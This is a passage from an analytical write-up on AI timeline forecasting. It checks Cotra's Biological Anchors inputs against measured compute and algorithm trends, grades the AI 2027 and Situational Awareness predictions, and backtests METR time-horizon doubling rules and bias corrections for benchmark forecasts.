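| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, up to the 1,000-fold limit | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year without a limit | 2032 |
| Compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 2035 |
| Both faster rates, without a limit on algorithms | 2030 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change this anchor's forecast by itself, because algorithms then reach their limit in 2026 instead of 2040 and growth in compute still has to cover the rest. Alexander writes that this correction alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but for this anchor the limit would also have to be removed. A list of a model's assumptions should therefore include its limits as well as its growth rates.

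The 2035 date is also misleading. It would require a single training run costing about $25 trillion, far above Cotra's limit of 1% of output. Enforcing that limit would delay the date to the early 2040s. The 2030 date would require a run costing about $200 billion, which is within the limit.

A later model shows that the compute requirement can matter as much as the growth rates. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up research, put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Alexander takes his measured rates from a 2025 rerun of that model, which changed two things:

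| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Requirement lowered from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The rerun, which allowed for slower growth later on, gave a date of around 2030. Lowering the requirement affected this date more than the measured growth rates did, although Alexander credits the growth rates. The lower requirement was also much less certain, because it relied on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

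### The same model with other people's inputs

Some questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were close enough to the assumptions in Cotra's model for Hadshar to use the superforecasters' median answers as another set of inputs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
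| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Cotra's 2.5 years for spending allows for the slowdown as it nears the limit.)

These inputs moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. The slower growth in spending that the superforecasters expected had the largest effect. By 2023, the most expensive training run had already cost more than they forecast for 2024. Their estimate of algorithmic progress was closer to the measured rate than Cotra's, although their question covered only image recognition.

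The superforecasters did not accept the model either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Anyone compiling such forecasts should store people's inputs and their overall forecasts separately, because a model built from someone's inputs may not reflect what that person believes.

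### Were the anchors or the conclusion at fault?

Cotra's date of 2050 is still far off, so it has not been proven wrong. Alexander calls it implausible because most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. The records show that some of her inputs were wrong, but not when transformative AI will arrive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that the anchors are no use for estimating how much compute AI needs. The evolution anchor, for instance, uses a nematode worm as the average ancestor. Alexander replied that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result. But this only shows that the average is close to that middle anchor. Removing the others doesn't help if the middle anchor has no real connection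 to what AI requires.

An error in the requirement matters less when growth is fast. A tenfold error moves the date by 2.6 years at Cotra's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, and by about one year at 10.7-fold. But the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, so the choice among them could still move the date by more than a decade, even at the faster rate.

Compute records can suggest that an anchor is too low, by showing that developers have passed it without producing transformative AI. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year from 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 was equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the median of the lifetime anchor, and no change comparable to the Industrial Revolution followed. If training compute and algorithms keep improving at their measured rates, the largest runs will pass the short-horizon median in about 2028. Each anchor is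 a range, so passing its median is evidence against it but does not rule it out.

Alexander also argues that METR's results rule out the shortest horizon, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This is weaker evidence because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped.

Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this has not happened. Some critics disagree, and point to models that have improved since 2024 by computing for longer before they answer. A progress series can show that time horizons grew faster from about 2024, but whether computing for longer counts as a new approach depends on the definition.

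A more personal objection is that Cotra started from the conclusion. On this view, a date in the 2050s seemed respectable in 2020, and if one input had pointed to a much earlier date, she would have adjusted another, perhaps without noticing. Her 2022 revision gives this some support, because she attributed it mainly to further thought and discussion rather than to events, so the model had evidently allowed earlier dates. But her main source for algorithms was the only study of its kind on modern AI that she knew of, and using its rate unchanged would still have left an 18-fold error. Dated copies of a model can show whether its inputs changed after new measurements came out or only after opinions shifted, though a dataset can't settle what motivated her.

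Two other critics identified the weak point much earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its complexity, depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that the algorithm forecast relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the model was overconfident because it used single values for chip prices and algorithmic progress instead of ranges. The medium-horizon example supports him, because without the limit, replacing Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with the measured one moves the date by about a decade. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as today's median forecast.

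### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario, makes dated predictions about many quantities, including revenue, benchmark scores and compute. In February 2026 its authors at the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 with a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. One way to calculate it is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

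For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months after the release. OpenAI had reached that value by October, six months after the release, so the actual pace was 2/6 = 0.33 times the scenario's.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Compute growth was mostly on pace, though the estimated size of the largest training run was very uncertain. AI's contribution to AI research was well behind the predicted pace.

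That last result comes mainly from a revised starting point. After publication, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. Suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold in a year, while the actual speed-up rises from 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold. The increase is the same, but the actual speed-up has only just reached the scenario's starting level. The assumed starting level was wrong, and a single figure for pace makes that error look like slow progress.

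The overall pace was about 65% when averaged by category. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight averaged (15 × 0.75 − 7) / 8 = 0.53. The authors preferred the category average because they were less sure about what compute would make possible than about how much there would be. Averaging by category also avoids counting closely related predictions as independent.

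### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of that year is 21 months after April 2025, and the end is 33 months after. Dividing both by the pace gives the adjusted dates:

21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or June 2029

This matches the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give earlier dates:

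| Average | Pace | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The end date moves by almost a year depending only on how the grader averages the same 15 results.

All these dates assume that the ratio of real progress to progress in the scenario stays constant. The authors doubted this because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow down. Allowing for that moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The assumption is also questionable because progress in the scenario speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research. Revenue growth in 2025 is weak evidence of whether that will happen. AI's contribution to research is more relevant, and it was one of the quantities furthest behind the scenario.

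The August 2026 grading put the pace at roughly 70–90%, with 75% as the main figure. The rise from 65% doesn't prove that AI progress had caught up, because the graded items had also changed. The new grading dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and graded AI's help with research separately for public and internal systems. Removing a score as poor as the one on SWE-Bench Verified would raise the average even if nothing else had changed. To measure a change in pace, a grader has to use the same predictions and weights on both dates.

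### Outside checks on the same scenario

Other gradings of *AI 2027* give different impressions, partly because they measure different things. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario. Over the scenario's first five months, that is about 0.8 times the scenario's pace. It also concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That is hard to reconcile with SWE-Bench Verified, where the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

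An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario and gives each one a status. After about a year the counts were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows total 27 predictions, which is 51% of all predictions, 61% of the testable ones, and 87% of the testable ones if "emerging" predictions are also excluded. These percentages don't measure pace, because a prediction that comes true six months late can still be counted as "confirmed". A pace multiplier would record the delay.

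According to the tracker, most predictions about capabilities are running late, while several about security and government are early. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI system in the scenario was due to have similar abilities. This pattern is more useful than the total for finding a failed assumption, because it suggests that dangerous uses need less general capability than the scenario assumed. But only four predictions have the status "behind", so many of the late ones must have other statuses. A compiler would need to regrade the predictions by date to test the pattern.

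### Situational Awareness after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A mid-2026 scorecard grades eight of its main predictions.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Compute and algorithms each improve about 3-fold a year | On track |
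| Investment accelerates towards $1 trillion | On track |
| Open models fade and US companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI research speeds up explosively in 2027–2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The second row is the most informative comparison with Biological Anchors. Aschenbrenner assumed that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow 10-fold a year. That is close to the measured 10.7-fold and far above Cotra's 2.4-fold. He wrote four years after Cotra, when better estimates of both trends existed, so his accuracy reflects better data more than better foresight. If these trends continue and AGI does not arrive by the end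 of 2027, the most likely error will be his assumption about how much capability a given amount of effective compute produces.

The one clear miss has little effect on his date for AGI. The best open models were about three to six months behind the leading closed ones and much cheaper, which undermines his argument that protecting secrets would give the United States a lasting advantage. Whether this counts as a miss depends on how a grader reads the claim, because the best models are still closed. The scorecard acknowledges this and already states that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models would reopen the question.

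The revenue forecast shows the risk of grading early. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The scorecard rated actual revenue as well behind that schedule, using spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. By July the two companies' combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion. The sketch was therefore nearly on time if it referred to the whole industry, but too high if it referred to a single company.

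## Backtesting trends and adjusting a current forecast

Comparing a model's assumptions with later data explains the error in one forecast. A backtest can measure how large a forecasting rule's errors usually are, which a reader also needs to know before relying on the rule.

Extrapolating a trend has worked at least once in AI. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. According to the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. But one success could be luck, and people tend to remember the extrapolations that worked.

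### Running a backtest

1. Write down the rule, including how many years of data it uses.
2. Choose a past date and open the vintage of the data from that date.
3. Fit the rule to that vintage.
4. Forecast one year ahead, two years ahead and so on.
5. Record each error with the date and the length of the forecast.
6. Move to the next date and repeat.

Suppose the rule is that a cost will keep changing at its average rate over the past five years. The cost halved from $100 in 2005 to $50 in 2010, so the compiler's 2010 forecast for 2015 is $25. The actual cost in 2015 was $30, or 1.2 times the forecast. The compiler records that ratio and repeats the calculation from 2011.

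Someone who tries twenty rules and reports only the best one will make it look more accurate than it is. To prevent this, the compiler can set aside the last few years of data, choose a rule using the rest, and then test it on the years set aside.

### What 53 technologies show

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran this kind of test on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. At each past date, they estimated the yearly rate of change from the previous five changes and projected it up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

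They also worked out how the errors should grow if each year's cost follows the trend plus a random shock. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes,

expected squared error ∝ τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from the new shocks that accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from a small error in the estimated rate, which adds the same amount to the forecast's error every year. The table gives the typical error in multiples of a technology's usual yearly shock.

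| Years ahead | Rate based on 5 changes | Rate based on 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so forecast errors accumulate. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at almost every forecast range up to 20 years. But they chose the strength of the autocorrelation to fit those same errors, so the match is not a fully independent test.

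The trend forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of the cost series were long enough to test this.

Two features of the study probably make trends look more dependable than they were. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out other data did not change the basic results. The forecasts also overlap, since one made in 2010 and one made in 2011 are tested against most of the same later years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial copies of the dataset and ran the same overlapping forecasts on each.

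### Two doubling times for AI

METR's published trends in time horizons give quite different forecasts:

7-month doubling: 2^(12/7) = 3.3-fold growth a year

131-day doubling: 2^(365/131) = 6.9-fold growth a year

After one year the forecasts differ about twofold, and after three years about ninefold. Both growth rates are uncertain. METR gives a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days for the long-run doubling time, or growth of 3.1- to 4.8-fold a year. Its interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or 4.8- to 10.6-fold a year, which starts about where the long-run range ends.

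A fair test of each trend uses only models released after the trend was fitted. The 7-month trend dates from March 2025, when the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 56 minutes. The 131-day trend dates from January 2026, when the best measured model was Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4.9 hours in METR's later, corrected figures.

| Model | Starting from | Months later | 7-month rule | 131-day rule | Measured horizon |
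|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5½ | 1.6 hours | Not a fair test | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 2.3 hours | Not a fair test | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ½ | 5.2 hours | 5.4 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2½ | 6.3 hours | 7.3 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5½ | 8.4 hours | 12 hours | At least 16 hours |
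| Best models of November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 16 hours | 34 hours | About 40 hours |

The last row uses 40 hours for the working week that Faisal reported. The Mythos row uses the date METR added the model to its chart, so both forecasts are slightly too generous.

Every model's horizon exceeded the forecasts. By November 2026 the horizon was about 2.5 times what the 7-month rule predicted, but only about 1.2 times what the 131-day rule predicted. The faster rule was clearly more accurate over this period, but the six results are not independent evidence of fast progress. Each model built on the one before, so a single acceleration could explain them all. The individual measurements are also weak. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes both forecasts, and the November figure comes from a newer set of longer tasks.

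Time horizons grew at least as fast after passing 30 minutes as before, although forecasters had good reason to distrust the 131-day rule in January 2026. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at under four minutes, so part of its speed could have come from the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian later identified. If that were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed beyond 30 minutes.

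This result also seems to conflict with the technology study, in which Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with more years of data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. More data helps when the underlying rate is constant, but if the rate has changed, older data pull the estimate towards a trend that no longer holds. A backtest on one series with one change of pace can't show how often the rate changes in AI.

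METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the data could greatly shift the predicted ceiling. These reasons are sensible, but they concern how well a curve describes data METR already had. A backtest would fit each curve to the data up to, say, the end of 2023, and compare its forecast for 2025 with the actual results.

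### The same trend from different dates

A forecast of fast progress can look wrong and then look much better within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for AI time horizons at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, such as an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 had only just passed two hours. Someone grading forecasts that month would have judged the fastest ones too aggressive. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours.

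A difference of two weeks can matter too. On 14 January 2026, Cotra started from a horizon of about five hours and a rate of slightly under two doublings a year, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. METR published the 131-day figure on 29 January, which gives about 42 hours from the same starting point. A backtest of her forecast that used the late-January data would include a growth rate she could not have seen.

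Trends can break even faster on a new kind of test. One study measured time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from the same year, estimates that GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The low end of its wider range is 8 minutes, which is still above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

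### Is it compute or the passage of time?

A trend line treats time as the cause of progress. If growth in compute is the real cause, the trend will slow down when compute does. Past data often can't show which is right, because compute and time have risen together. Suppose that

log(horizon) = a + b × log(compute) + c × time

where b is the effect of compute and c is the effect of everything else that improves from year to year. If compute grows at a steady rate g, then log(compute) rises by g each year, and

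yearly growth in log(horizon) = b × g + c

The data determine only the total, so many combinations of b and c fit equally well, but they give very different forecasts if g changes. In this invented example, horizons and compute have both grown fourfold a year, and compute growth then falls to twofold a year.

| Explanation of past growth | New yearly growth in horizon | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|
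| All from compute | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| Half from compute, on a logarithmic scale | 2.8-fold | 181-fold |
| None from compute | 4-fold | 1,024-fold |

Separating them requires models that break the usual pattern: small models trained late and large models trained early. Here is another invented example.

| Year of training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
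| 2026 | 40 minutes | 120 minutes |

Someone who has only the small 2024 model and the large 2026 model can't tell how much of the 12-fold gain between them came from compute and how much from other progress. The other two models show that ten times the compute gives a threefold gain, and two years of other progress gives a fourfold gain.

Large early models are rare because they were expensive, but companies release small new models all the time. Costa's table had no time horizons for open models. METR's log of results includes several, such as DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and some Qwen models, so someone compiling the dataset can probably fill in some of these gaps now. The dataset should also flag models distilled from larger ones.

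Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared open models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently compute was divided between model size and data.

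This evidence is limited, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast depends more on a theoretical assumption that better algorithms come from experiments, that experiments need compute, and that the supply of researchers is not the main limit. Under this assumption, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, so both b × g and c shrink. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too, and a 7-month doubling time becomes 14 months. The assumption rules out a scenario in which AI systems do so much of the research that progress accelerates without more hardware, so the forecast carries little weight for anyone who considers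 that scenario likely.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied their model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. The delay is longer for an 80% success rate, at seven years, because AI would reach that rate later, after more years of slower compute growth.

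The 2029 date already looks too late. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings from the November 2026 level. Two doublings take until about August 2027 at the 131-day rate and until early 2028 at the 7-month rate. If either rate holds, models will pass this milestone before most of the projected slowdown, so the delay to 2033 will not happen. The recent acceleration also fits the theory poorly, because Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown steadily since 2020, with no matching jump. Whitfill and colleagues count compute for experiments as well, so a surge in experiment compute could still explain the acceleration. Their main claim, that slower growth in compute slows progress, remains untested because compute growth has not yet slowed.

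### Correcting a forecast

A compiler can also use past errors to correct a new forecast, whether it came from a trend or from a person:

1. Collect resolved forecasts of the same kind of quantity, over a similar period and from similar people. Choose them before looking at the errors.
2. Subtract each forecast from the outcome and average the results.
3. Work out how much that average could vary by chance, allowing for causes that the forecasts share.
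4. Move the new forecast by part of the average error. The stronger the evidence of bias, the larger the part.
5. Set the range so that it matches the spread of past errors.

The 2025 survey had four benchmarks scored in percentages.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20.0 points |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
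| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

The average error is +6.6 points, so the forecasts were somewhat too low. The errors have a standard deviation of 12.1 points, which gives

standard error = 12.1 / √4 = 6.0 points

With only four cases, the 95% interval for the average error runs from about −13 to +26 points, so the forecasters may have had no bias, or a bias in the other direction. Changing a single entry also shifts the average, which would be +5.0 points with the OSWorld result that Epoch AI first published, 66.3%.

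The real uncertainty is larger, because the same new models raised all four scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the four benchmarks provide about as much information as two independent ones, and the standard error is at least 8 points.

A common way to handle weak evidence is to apply only part of the correction. If b is the size of bias the compiler would have considered typical before seeing the results,

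share to apply = b² / (b² + standard error²)

If b is 5 points and the standard error is 6, the share is 25/61, or 41%, and the correction is +2.7 points. A new forecast of 60% becomes about 63%. The 80% range, based on the spread of past errors and widened because there are only four, is roughly 22 points either side, or 41% to 85%.

Adding percentage points works badly near 0% and 100%, since adding 6.6 points to a 97% forecast gives more than 100%. Making the correction in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), avoids this. On that scale the average error is +0.27 with a standard error of 0.34, so there is still no clear bias. Adding the full 0.27 would move a 60% forecast to 66%, but a 95% forecast only to 96%.

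The compiler can check whether a correction would have helped by leaving out one benchmark at a time and correcting its forecast by the average error of the other three. For SWE-Bench Verified, this adds 11.1 points and moves the forecast from 88% to 99%, further from the actual result of 81%. Across all four benchmarks, the full correction raises the average miss from 10.1 to 13.0 points. Applying 41% of the correction gives an average miss of 11.1 points, still slightly worse than no correction. All four results arrived at the same time, so this tests whether the bias carries over between benchmarks, not between years. On this evidence, a compiler should hardly move the centre of a benchmark forecast.

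Across the survey's five benchmarks, about 81% of participants' 80% intervals contained the outcome, so their ranges for test scores did not appear too narrow. For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained it. Someone correcting a revenue forecast from a similar group has better grounds for widening the range than for multiplying the forecast by 1.9, because the 1.9 figure comes from a single outcome.

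### From next year to the long run

Evidence about one-year forecasts becomes weaker as the forecast gets longer. The formula from the technology study gives a rough idea of how much. With six years of data, as METR had in 2025, the typical error five years ahead is

√((5 + 25/6) / (1 + 1/6)) = 2.8

times the error one year ahead, on a logarithmic scale. If a trend usually misses by a factor of 2 after one year, it would miss by a factor of 2^2.8, or about 7, after five. At a 7-month doubling time, a sevenfold error moves a milestone by about 20 months. This assumes that AI progress varies in the same way as the cost of chemicals and solar panels, which nobody has shown.

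People's short-range track records may not be a good guide to their long-range accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of risks by 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute found none of the correlations statistically significant.

Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods. The comparison shows only what accurate people believe about 2100, since nobody knows the outcomes yet. The accuracy scores are also rough, because they come from 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. Once the tournament's questions for 2030 resolve, researchers will be able to test directly whether people who did well over two or three years also do well over eight.

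In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues give reasons to doubt AGI forecasts beyond the lack of resolved ones. Good calibration on precise questions about next year may not carry over to vague questions about the distant future. There are also no data on how to weight the views of AI researchers, who lack forecasting expertise, against those of superforecasters, who lack AI expertise. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. By robust they mean consistent and independent, and they note that the ratings do not measure accuracy.

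They also point out that forecasts can change what happens. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

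This complicates a backtest in two ways. A trend that companies adopt as a target will look more predictable than one nobody is trying to follow. This may affect Farmer and Lafond's data, since transistors and memory chips are among its 53 technologies. Conversely, if a forecast of a dangerous capability leads developers to prevent it, the forecast will count as a miss although it was useful. The prediction record can include whether the people who controlled the outcome knew of the forecast, but it can't show what they would have done without it.

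These doubts are serious, but they also apply to uncorrected forecasts. Leaving a forecast unchanged assumes that its average error is zero, which needs evidence too. Where similar forecasts resolve every year, as with benchmarks and revenue, a compiler can apply a small correction, check it the following year and drop it if it made the forecasts worse. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend systematically comparing influential models with outcomes as evidence accumulates.

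There is no such check for AGI dates, so moving the date by an average error from one-year questions would be arbitrary. Correcting the inputs is easier to defend. A forecaster whose model assumes a 7-month doubling time can rerun it with a 131-day doubling time and with a slowdown in compute, and report the resulting range of dates. Sarma and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on what would force a revision. For example, they say that AI completing software projects of several weeks without help would call longer timelines into question. If AI can complete tasks of one working week in November 2026, it would reach two-week tasks around the end of March 2027 with a 131-day doubling time, and in June with a 7-month one.
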